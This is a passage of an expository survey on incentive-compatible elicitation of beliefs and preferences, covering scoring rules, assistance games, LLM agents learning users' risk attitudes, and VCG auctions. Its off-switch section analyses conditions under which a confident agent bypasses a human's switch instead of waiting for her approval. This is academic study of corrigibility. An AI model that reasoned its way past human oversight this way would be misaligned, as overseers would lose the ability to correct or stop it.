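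Karni and Safra (1987), in *'Preference Reversal' and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved that the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism reveals a person's certainty equivalents for lotteries only if their preferences are linear in the probabilities, as expected utility requires. Someone who violates the independence axiom may do better by stating a price other than their certainty equivalent.

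Take a seller who follows Buchak's rule from the previous section, with utility linear in money and $r(p) = p^2$. An even chance of 100 dollars is worth $0.5^2 \times 100 = 25$ dollars to her. Offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If she states a price of $100s$, her chance of ending up with at least $100t$ dollars is $1 - s/2$ when $t$ is at most $s$, and $1 - t + s/2$ when $t$ is larger. Squaring these chances and adding them up gives the value of the whole procedure to her:

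$$100\left[s\left(1-\tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2 + \int_s^1 \left(1 - t + \tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2 dt\right].$$

This is highest at $s = (3-\sqrt{5})/2$, so she states about 38 dollars instead of 25. A sure 30 dollars would appeal to her because it is certain. But before the draw, an offer of 30 is only one of many possible results, and planning to accept it gives her no certainty.

Karni and Safra were trying to explain preference reversal, in which people choose a fairly safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. They showed that people with transitive preferences could do this if they violated independence. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded that violations of independence don't adequately explain the reversals. Their main explanation is that people give the size of the prize more weight when they set a price than when they choose,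 and so overprice long shots. If so, an agent predicting its principal's choices should ask her to choose rather than set prices, because a better payment rule would not remove the bias in her prices.

### Paying for one answer out of many

If an agent asks someone twenty questions and pays for all twenty answers, the best answer to one question can depend on the rewards for the others. In an example from Ohio State University, someone who would rather have a piece of fruit than a single shoe may still choose the left shoe in one question and the right shoe in another, because together they make a pair. Similarly, someone who hates risk may choose a stock over a treasury bill every time, because a portfolio of many stocks is fairly safe.

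The usual remedy is to draw one question at random at the end and pay only for that answer. In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) prove that this makes honesty optimal under a single assumption, monotonicity, which means that a person never picks an option when another would leave her at least as well off in every draw and better off in some. If she has given a false answer, correcting it changes nothing when the draw picks another question and gives her something she prefers when it picks this one. A person with monotone preferences therefore corrects every false answer. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy also prove that random payment is essentially the only incentive-compatible rule if the experimenter assumes nothing else. Paying for every answer requires a further assumption, which rules out complementarities, such as the pair of shoes, among a person's top choices.

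Monotonicity is weaker than expected utility, which seems to conflict with Karni and Safra's result. The random-price procedure is a case of random payment, in which each possible offer is a question and the draw picks the one that counts. The seller who states 38 dollars violates monotonicity, because if the offer is 30 she keeps a gamble worth only 25 to her. She states 38 because she merges the draw and the gamble into one lottery and judges only the total. If she treats each possible offer as a separate decision, she states 25, even though she still violates independence.

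Whether people merge their decisions seems to depend partly on how the choices are presented. Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, tested random payment with a type of list used to measure risk attitudes, and found that it became incentive-compatible once people saw the choices separately. Random payment is harder to use for measuring ambiguity aversion. The index in the previous section requires bets on both red and black. If a random draw decides which bet is paid, it hedges as well as the coin toss described there, so an ambiguity-averse person may choose the unknown urn both times and look neutral. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices into a single problem, while the rest treated each choice separately.

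### Paying for forecasts

The bicycle agent also needs probabilities, such as the chance that a seller will accept 40 dollars. Suppose it asks someone who knows the seller. This forecaster believes the chance is $p$, reports $q$, and receives $f(q)$ if the seller accepts and $g(q)$ if not. The agent needs payments that make $q = p$ the best report for every $p$. One way to get them is to choose any positive function $h$ and set

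$$f'(q) = h(q)(1-q), \qquad g'(q) = -h(q)\,q.$$

The forecaster's expected payment then changes with the report at the rate

$$p f'(q) + (1-p) g'(q) = h(q)(p - q),$$

which is positive while the report is below the belief and negative once it is above. A risk-neutral forecaster therefore does best by reporting $p$ exactly. Payments with this property are called strictly proper scoring rules. If $h$ is constant at 200 dollars, the result is the quadratic scoring rule,

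$$f(q) = 100\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr), \qquad g(q) = 100\,(1-q^2),$$

and a false report costs $100(p-q)^2$ dollars on average. Setting $h(q) = 1/(q(1-q))$ gives the logarithmic rule, which penalises confident errors without limit.

Proper scoring rules all reward honesty, but they differ in how much they reward research. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers an expert who can pay to flip a coin to learn about its bias. The number of flips worth paying for depends on the scoring rule.

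Risk aversion upsets the quadratic rule. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and says so receives 96 dollars if the event happens and 36 if it doesn't. If her utility is the square root of the payment, she maximises

$$0.8\sqrt{1-(1-q)^2} + 0.2\sqrt{1-q^2},$$

and her best report is about 0.74. It pays 93 dollars or 46, so she gives up 3 dollars in the likely case to gain 10 in the unlikely one. This insurance costs her only 40 cents on average. An agent that takes her report at face value will think she is less sure than she is.

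The remedy for distortions caused by attitudes to risk is to pay forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of money. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) describes a rule under which the forecaster wins the prize if her squared error is smaller than a random number. With a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a report of 0.8 wins with probability 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Since she can only win or lose, any forecaster who prefers winning wants the highest overall chance of it, however she feels about risk, and reporting her true belief gives her that chance. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic rule. *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) confirmed this with separate groups of participants for the two rules.

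### An experiment in which explaining the reward made answers worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, examined whether the binarised rule's incentives are what makes people honest. In each of ten rounds, students in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and read the chance, for example 8 in 10, that the computer would select the red one. Their first task was simply to report that chance, so the experimenters knew the honest answer. The prize was 8 dollars, and everyone heard that an accurate guess gave the best chance of winning it. Groups of about 60 students differed in what else they learned about the payment:

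| Information about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A short description of the draw, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only the assurance that accuracy pays | 21.7% | 20.3% |

With full information, 15% of the students were honest in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who had only the assurance. Most of the extra false reports were shifted towards 50%. The figures on the screen show why this is tempting. Reporting 70% instead of an honest 80% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue and lowers it from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. The overall chance of winning falls by only one percentage point. One student wrote about staying near 50% because it gave a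 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

As the theory of the binarised rule implies, the students' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. But the theory also assumes that people combine the two chances correctly and care only about the total. The calculator did this arithmetic for the students and removed the pull towards 50%, yet false reports were still much more common than in the group that had only the assurance.

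Repeating a number from the screen is unusually easy, and incentives might matter more when a forecast takes effort. The students also made harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. The effect on these guesses was smaller but in the same direction, with 33% more than 15 points off under full information, compared with 25 to 28% in most of the other conditions. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure for eliciting beliefs.

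Such a bias can change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on competition without showing the figures, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. With the figures shown, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with withholding information from people about their own payment. The short description looks like a good compromise, because its results were close to those of the assurance alone and anyone who wants the exact figures can work them out from it.

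### When the listener acts on the forecast

So far the forecast has not affected which outcome the questioner sees. It does when a company asks an expert how likely a solar project and a wind project are to make a profit, builds the more promising one, and pays for accuracy on that project alone. Suppose the expert believes that solar has a 50% chance and wind 5%. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast leads the company to build solar and earns the expert 75 dollars on average. The expert can do better by reporting 0% for solar and an honest 5% for wind. The company then builds wind, and the expert earns about 95 dollars on average for correctly predicting a probable loss. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the general problem that such an expert recommends whatever is easiest to predict.

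In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found a payment rule that solves this problem when the company always picks the project with the highest reported chance of success. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) presents the rule, which on our scale pays $100(2q - q^2)$ after a success and $-100q^2$ after a failure, where $q$ is the reported chance for the chosen project. The success payment is the same as before, but the failure payment is 100 dollars lower. An honest expert now earns $100p^2$ on average, or 25 dollars for solar and 25 cents for wind, and so wants the company to build the better project.

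The expert still has no reason to be accurate about wind, because any figure below 50% leads to the same decision and the same pay. No payment rule can fix this for a company that always follows the forecast, because it never sees how the rejected project would have turned out. The incentive to lie also returns if several experts take turns and each is paid only for improving on the previous forecast. In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), the current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert tells the truth, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, having not improved the wind forecast. If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company builds solar and pays the expert for correcting the solar forecast.

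Their solution is to choose at random. The company gives every project some chance of going ahead and divides the score by that chance:

$$\text{payment} = \frac{S(q_a, \text{outcome})}{R(a)},$$

where $R(a)$ is the probability of choosing project $a$ and $S$ is any strictly proper rule. The division cancels the probability, so the expert expects the same total as if the company carried out both projects and scored both forecasts. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant with time to grade only one exam question per student. If every question might be the one, and the rarer ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

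The company can choose the better project 95% of the time, but it must build the worse one the other 5%. Once it has the forecast, it will be tempted to skip the draw, and an expert who expects this has no reason to forecast the worse-looking project carefully. The payments also vary more, since a 100-dollar score becomes a 2,000-dollar payment when the unlikely project goes ahead.

Some experts care about the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely enough to justify renting a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor will see whether it rains whatever she decides, so she does not need to randomise. Suppose she rents the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 40%, and the forecaster gets 20 dollars if she does.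 Even a forecaster who is certain it will stay dry gains by reporting 40%, because the false report costs only 16 dollars under the quadratic rule.

Boutilier subtracts the forecaster's private benefit from the score. If the mayor deducts 20 dollars whenever she rents the hall, the forecaster's total is just the quadratic score, and honesty is optimal again. He proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision taken. The score must also be high enough that the forecaster chooses to take part. If the most it could pay were 10 dollars, a forecaster who expected the mayor to rent the hall anyway would say nothing and keep the 20 dollars.

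The mayor has to know how large the private benefit is. If she knows each such benefit only to within $\delta$ dollars, the forecaster can gain at most $2\delta$ by lying. Boutilier also shows that the harm is limited, because the forecaster is most tempted to lie when the true chance is near the mayor's threshold, where the choice matters least to her. In his model, the mayor takes the best decision for the forecast she receives. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) instead considers a principal who designs both the score and the rule for approving a proposal, and finds that the approval rule that is best for the principal removes the expert's incentive to be honest.

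Oesterheld and Conitzer return to a company that always follows the advice and sees only what happens next, but their expert only recommends an action and states its expected utility to the company, rather than giving a full forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that rewards good recommendations cannot also strictly reward honesty about any other feature of the outcome, such as its variance. Every rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Othman and Sandholm's payment is an example. Suppose a share pays 100 dollars if the project succeeds, and the price rises steadily as the expert buys, from zero at the start to 100 dollars after two shares. The expert can buy fractions of a share. An expert who thinks the chance of success is 50% buys until the price reaches 50 dollars, which happens after one share. The number of shares bought therefore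 reveals the expected value, and owning them makes the expert want the project to succeed. The company must not let the expert bet against the project, because that would reward bad advice.

If the advice seeker can judge a recommendation without following it, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) offers the simpler option of paying the adviser according to how well the recommended action would have turned out. The mayor could do this because she sees the weather either way, but the energy company could not.

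| Scheme | What the expert has reason to report honestly | What the scheme requires |
|---|---|---|
| Othman and Sandholm | The chosen action's chance of success | A single expert with no stake in the decision |
| Chen and colleagues | The outcomes of every action | A real chance of taking even the worst action |
| Boutilier | The chance of an event that the decision doesn't affect | Knowledge of the expert's stake in the decision |
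| Oesterheld and Conitzer | The best action and its expected utility | A measurable result in which the expert can hold a share |

All four schemes assume that the expert is risk-neutral about the payment. Paying in chances of a prize would relax that assumption, but it works poorly with random decisions. If the company builds wind 5% of the time, the score for wind is divided by 0.05, so it cannot exceed a 5% chance of the prize before the division without exceeding 100% afterwards. A false report about wind then lowers the expert's chance of the prize by only a twentieth as much as it did for the students in Pittsburgh, many of whom misreported despite the larger loss.

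## An AI agent acting for one person whose preferences it must learn

The experts in the previous section needed the right payments because they had interests of their own. An agent built to serve one principal need not have any. Its designer can make it pursue only the principal's utility, and the main difficulty is then that it doesn't know her utility function. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described this situation as a game, now often called an assistance game.

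The game has two players, a person and an agent. At the start the person observes a parameter $\theta$ that describes what she wants. The agent doesn't see $\theta$ and knows only how likely each value is. Both then act step by step, and each sees what the other does. At each step $t$ both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world $s_t$, the person's action $a^P_t$, the agent's action $a^A_t$ and $\theta$. Together they try to maximise

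$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^P_t, a^A_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

In the assistance game, the agent shares the principal's reward but not her tastes. If it watches her in the morning and infers that she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself. The game also differs from the usual economic model of employment, in which the employee has wishes of his own and the employer designs his pay to steer them. Here the players differ only in that the agent doesn't know $\theta$, which the designer could program in if they could write it down.

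Because the reward is shared, the person gains by teaching and the agent by learning. Older methods, known as inverse reinforcement learning, infer what someone wants by watching them and assuming they do each task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show why this assumption can fail. A person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The agent can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$.

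Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the agent initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But an agent that assumes she chose the option worth most to her would then conclude that $\theta$ is above 0.5, and 0.75 on average. It would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the agent concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.04 on what she makes herself and gains 3.2 on what the agent makes. Designers should expect users to do things they would not do alone in order to communicate their preferences.

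Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent in this game can act optimally knowing only the current state and its current belief about $\theta$, without remembering everything that has happened. This makes the game much easier to solve than most problems with two decision-makers, though it remains hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor and drops the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the person still acted to teach the agent, and the agent still interpreted her actions as teaching.

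### What a question is worth

The agent can also ask. If $y$ stands for the answer, the value of a question is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

The first term is the expected utility of choosing the best action after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected utility of acting now. $V$ cannot be negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. The agent should ask whenever $V$ is greater than the utility lost by bothering its principal.

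Suppose a buyer can gain 35 dollars by accepting the current offer for a bicycle, or hold out for a 65% chance of gaining 60 dollars and otherwise gain nothing. Her agent thinks she is equally likely to be risk-neutral or cautious, where cautious means that her utility is the square root of her gain. Holding out is worth a sure 39 dollars to a risk-neutral buyer and about 25 to a cautious one. The average is 32, so an agent that has to act now should accept the offer. If the agent asks first, it can hold out for a risk-neutral buyer and accept for a cautious one. That is worth 37 dollars on average, 2 more than accepting without asking.

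Asking is worth something only if the answer could change the decision. If the agent were already 90% sure that she is cautious, asking would be worth only 40 cents. If the chance of success were 90%, both kinds of buyer would want to hold out, and asking would be worth nothing. Utility functions have no natural common unit, so averaging over the kinds of buyer she might be requires choosing one. This example uses dollars received for certain.

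### The off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues apply this reasoning to whether an agent would let a person turn it off. The agent can act at once, bypassing her; announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. She can judge the proposed plan even though she can't write down her utility function.

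Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. If the agent waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which yields $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average. Waiting therefore yields 4 more, so the agent has a reason to leave the switch alone even though it thinks the plan is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that waiting is never worse when the person judges correctly, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

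Now suppose she errs at rate $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting then yields

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e,$$

which is more than 2 only while $e$ is below 0.4. For a plan that is good with any probability $p$ above one half, the same algebra gives the condition $e < 1-p$. In other words, the agent waits only if she is wrong less often than it would be by going ahead. An agent that is 95% sure of its plan bypasses anyone who errs more than 5% of the time.

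That rule assumes the stakes are equal. If a bad plan would cost 100 instead of 10, an agent that is 95% sure expects 4.5 from acting and $9.5 - 14.5e$ from waiting, so it will wait for a judge who errs up to 34% of the time. Safety in this model therefore depends on how bad the agent believes the worst case could be, as well as on how sure it is that the plan is good.

The person's decision has to depend on whether the plan is good. If a storm might cut the power with probability one half, leaving the machine exposed to the storm yields only 1, half of what acting yields, and the agent would do better to install a battery. A person who presses the switch at random is no different. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. In their own model of human error,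 people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The chance that the person allows a plan worth $U$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-U/\beta)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable judge. The pattern is the same as with a fixed error rate: the agent becomes more willing to wait as its uncertainty grows and less willing as $\beta$ grows.

Waiting for permission is a stronger commitment than asking for advice. If she errs 45% of the time, waiting is worth 1.5 and the agent prefers to act. It can still ask her opinion without harm, but the answer won't change its decision, because even if she says no, the chance that the plan is good falls only from 60% to 55%. An assistance-game agent therefore obeys only people it considers reliable enough, though it is willing to listen to anyone.

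### An agent that is too sure, or wrong about the person

An agent should become more certain as it learns, which gives it less reason to wait for her decision. If it thinks it knows exactly what the plan is worth to her, it will bypass her if there is any chance she will make a mistake. This is harmless if its confidence is justified, since she would have little to correct in a plan that really is 99% likely to be good.

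The agent can do worse by acting than by waiting when its confidence is unjustified. Suppose it puts the chance that a plan is good at 99% when only 60% of such plans are good, and the person errs 5% of the time. The agent acts and gets 2 on average, but would have gotten 5.5 by waiting. Objecting wouldn't help the person much, because the agent would still think the plan 84% likely to be good after she said no.

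Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend giving machines "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about their objectives, but this recommendation does not include a method for achieving that level. They also point out that knowing a person's utility function exactly does not make an agent certain about a plan, because she may know a fact about the world that the agent doesn't. A well-built agent should therefore keep some doubt about the consequences of its plans even after it has learned her preferences.

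Later papers have changed the game's form without removing this difficulty. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance first draws the plan's value from a known distribution, which makes the game a standard one of incomplete information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises that setting as artificial and has the person send the agent a message instead. She has no incentive to lie in that version, but an agent that is very sure what she wants and knows she is irrational still has less reason to defer.

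The agent may also have the wrong model of how she makes decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, note that nearly all methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people choose optimally, or optimally apart from random noise. But people make systematic mistakes, and a mistaken choice under one set of preferences can look just like a correct choice under another.

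Laidlaw and Russell give a partial answer by studying decisions made under uncertainty. An emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests were always conclusive, every doctor would treat the same patients, and an observer would learn nothing about how they weigh missing a heart attack against treating someone needlessly. With inconclusive tests, a doctor treats once the probability of a heart attack passes some threshold. A threshold of 0.2 means that she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as needless treatment. The number of decisions an observer must see to estimate the threshold grows in proportion to the precision required, and it is larger if few patients are close to the threshold.

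They then prove that the threshold can still be recovered from some imperfect doctors, such as one who ignores part of the patient's record but makes the best use of the rest. Under a further technical condition, the observer doesn't need to know which part she ignores. These results do not cover a doctor who distorts the probabilities. If she treats every patient whose chance of a heart attack is at least 10%, she may consider a missed case nine times as bad as needless treatment, or she may consider it four times as bad and count a 10% chance as 20%, and the observer cannot find out which by watching more of her decisions.

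If an agent may misjudge people, its designer has to consider whether waiting too often or too rarely would do more harm. In the example with equal stakes and a 60% chance of success, waiting too rarely does more harm. An agent that trusts a judge who actually errs 45% of the time loses 0.5 on average, while one that believes a judge errs 45% of the time when the true rate is 5% loses 3.5. The balance is different for the toddler in the car, where an agent that is right to be 99% sure loses 4.9 by waiting for a judge who presses the switch at random. A rule of always deferring makes most sense where the agent's confidence is hard to check and the person is a competent adult.

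### Describing preferences and demonstrating them

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested two ways of conveying a person's attitude to risk to an AI agent. American adults recruited online chose between lotteries in 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries, and later they made their own choices in 13 new pairs. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions, then counted how often each copy made the same choice as the participant in the new pairs.

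Ellis and Huang paid each participant for one randomly drawn choice, which could be the participant's own or an agent's, so participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously. While making the new choices, participants did not know that these would be used to grade the agents. Otherwise they might have tried to match their own instructions. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were useless, such as "select A", which left 267 participants.

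| What the agent knew about the participant | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries where the better one was fairly obvious | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The language model did better when given people's choices than when given their written instructions, but only by three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to equal the written instructions if the lotteries were hard to compare or tested for violations of expected utility. Easy pairs were less informative because most people answer them the same way. For decades, economists have used expected-utility models that represent each person's caution with one number. Such a model, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75%, so the language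 model had no advantage over it.

Results differed widely between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants and the agent with the instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Ellis and Huang counted how many of four Allais-type patterns each person showed. Among those who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional pattern lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent with the instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. They tentatively suggest that someone who also weights probabilities has more to describe in her instructions, while her choices already reflect that weighting.

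The instructions that Claude wrote show that text can convey nearly as much information as the choices do. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own, and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. But Claude needed to see all 13 choices to write them, so this method helps only a principal who has already made those choices. She gains a description that she can read and correct. People may not correct such a draft well, though, since participants were poor judges of their own instructions. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference chose the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

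Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar results, with two exceptions. First, instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote did no better than people's own, at 71%, although it reached 74% with instructions that Claude wrote. Second, when the models had both the choices and the instructions and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The model a principal uses therefore affects how much weight her instructions get when they conflict with her choices.

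### Copying an attitude to risk or picking one from a list

An agent could handle risk by imitating how its user behaves, following her description of herself, or learning from her choices between lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities reviewed these methods with a grant from OpenAI, and they have the least confidence in lotteries. They conclude from research in behavioural economics that people's actual behaviour is a better guide than their hypothetical choices, and that general self-reports and track records are more reliable than preferences between lotteries.

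Ellis and Huang found that lottery choices were more informative to their agents than written statements, which only appears to contradict this conclusion because the two studies concern different things. Ellis and Huang used choices between lotteries to predict more choices between lotteries, in the same session and with real money at stake. Their participants also wrote rules for picking lotteries, which is harder than saying how willing one is to take risks in general. The experiment is good evidence that an agent which has to choose lotteries should see some lottery choices first. It is much weaker evidence about whether 13 such choices would help an agent manage someone's pension, which is closer to what Clatterbuck and colleagues had in mind.

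The newer data support them on a second point, their suggestion that sorting users into a few preset risk classes may work better than trying to copy each person exactly, because the best information about a user is coarse. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two well-chosen answers raised the match rate from 65% to about 71%, and the other eleven added only about three points. One number per person was also enough to equal the language model's performance.

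The bicycle example shows why rough classes can be good enough. If the buyer's utility is her gain raised to the power $a$, she should hold out for the 65% chance of gaining 60 dollars when $a$ is above about 0.8 and otherwise accept the sure 35. To decide this one question, an agent only needs to know whether her $a$ is above or below that threshold. Suppose the agent has two classes, $a = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, and puts a buyer whose $a$ is actually 0.77 in the first. It wrongly holds out, but she is so close to indifferent that the mistake is equivalent to losing about 70 cents. A buyer far from every class would lose more.

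A list also lets developers leave out reckless attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have moral, legal and reputational reasons to do so. Because developers have these reasons to restrict the list, they shouldn't be the only ones responsible for justifying it, and a user who gets a more cautious agent than she asked for should know that.

Somebody still has to put each user in a class, and a language model may do it from stereotypes. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small models descriptions of 400 invented people and asked whether each person was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama3-8B classed 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse. For OLMo-2-7B, the figures were 90% and 16%. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with research showing that women are more risk-averse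 on average. But an average difference does not justify putting nearly every woman in the same class, and because the people were invented, they had no true attitudes to check the answers against.

When the same models produced certainty equivalents for these people, the differences between men and women and between age groups disappeared. Liu and colleagues trained the models to do better on such tasks, using statements about risk that matched each person's label. But a model had assigned those labels through the same kind of classification, so the training could make the models more consistent without making them more accurate about real users. The models were small even for their time, and stronger ones may do better, but asking the user two questions would avoid the problem.

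### A five-minute chat about books

An agent choosing between lotteries can do fairly well without knowing whom it serves, because nearly everyone prefers more money. Tastes in books vary more. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they like to read. An agent then tried to trade each person's book for one they would like better, much as in the company's earlier market. This time the participants also ranked 10 books, so the researchers could compare each person's ranking with the agent's.

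After a five-minute chat, the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent put about 27 in the right order. Guessing would get 22 or 23, so the improvement is modest, though the agents had little information.

The agents traded well with what they knew, and the market fell short of its potential mostly because they lacked information about their principals. Anthropic also reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. A stronger model may therefore win more negotiations, but it still has to learn its principal's preferences before it can negotiate for them.

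The value of a single question suggests what a longer conversation might be worth. Suppose an agent can get either of two books, its principal values the right one at $5 more than the other, and the agent has a 61% chance of choosing correctly. Asking her raises that chance to 100%, which is worth 39% of $5, or $1.95. If she can answer in a few seconds, the agent should ask before it trades.

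## Auction payments that make truthful reports the best strategy

An agent that has learned its principal's valuation may have to report it to an auctioneer. If the winner pays its own bid, a winner that bid its valuation gains nothing, so every bidder has a reason to bid less and must guess how much less. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidders don't need to guess if the winner pays the highest losing bid instead.

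*Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms* (Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of three agents who value a hockey ticket at 900, 1,000 and 400 dollars. If all three bid honestly in a second-price auction, the second agent wins and pays 900 dollars. To prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, consider an agent with valuation $v$, and let $m$ be the highest other bid. If the agent bids above $m$, it buys the ticket for $m$, and if it bids below $m$, it gets nothing. The agent therefore wants to win when $v > m$ and lose when $v < m$, and bidding $v$ achieves both, whatever $m$ is. As with the random price of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, the bid determines whether the agent buys but not the price it pays.

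### Several items at once

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this rule to several items, and to any group decision in which money can change hands. Each agent $i$ reports a value $v_i(x)$ for every possible outcome $x$. The auctioneer chooses the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total and charges agent $i$

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*).$$

The first term is the highest total value the other agents could have received if $i$ had not taken part, and the second is the total value they receive with $i$ present. Agent $i$ pays the difference, which is the loss it causes them.

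Suppose A offers 10 for two items together, B offers 7 for the first item, and C offers 6 for the second. Selling to B and C gives a total of 13, which beats A's 10.

| Bidder | Others' best total without this bidder | Others' total in the chosen outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The proof that honesty is dominant takes one line of algebra. Agent $i$'s value for the outcome minus its payment is

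$$\Bigl[v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*)\Bigr] - \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x).$$

Agent $i$ cannot affect the last term. The bracket is the total value of the outcome, and if $i$ reports honestly, the auctioneer chooses the outcome that maximizes this total. A lie can only lower the total or leave it unchanged.

Given the other two bids, B can have the first item for 4, the second for 10, both for 10, or nothing for free. B's own bid does not affect these prices, and the auctioneer uses it only to find which option B likes best. According to Novikov, every strategyproof mechanism works this way, with each agent facing a menu that does not depend on its own report and receiving its favourite entry.

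The seller may be less satisfied, because it receives only 7 when A offered 10. Such low prices also give a bidder a reason to pose as several people, and the proof does not cover that case.

### When the type is a single number

Sellers often care more about revenue than about total value, so it is useful to know which other rules can be strategyproof. Suppose each agent's type is one number, and let $x(b)$ be the chance that an agent wins with a bid of $b$ while the other bids stay fixed. If $p(b)$ is its average payment, an agent with value $v$ must not gain by bidding $b$, and an agent with value $b$ must not gain by bidding $v$:

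$$v\,x(v) - p(v) \ge v\,x(b) - p(b), \qquad b\,x(b) - p(b) \ge b\,x(v) - p(v).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(v-b)(x(v)-x(b)) \ge 0$, so the chance of winning must not fall as the bid rises. A rule that gives the item to the second-highest bidder violates this condition, so no payments can make truthful bidding the best strategy under that rule.

If the chance never falls, suitable payments always exist. Once an agent that bids zero pays nothing, they must be

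$$p(b) = b\,x(b) - \int_0^b x(z)\,dz.$$

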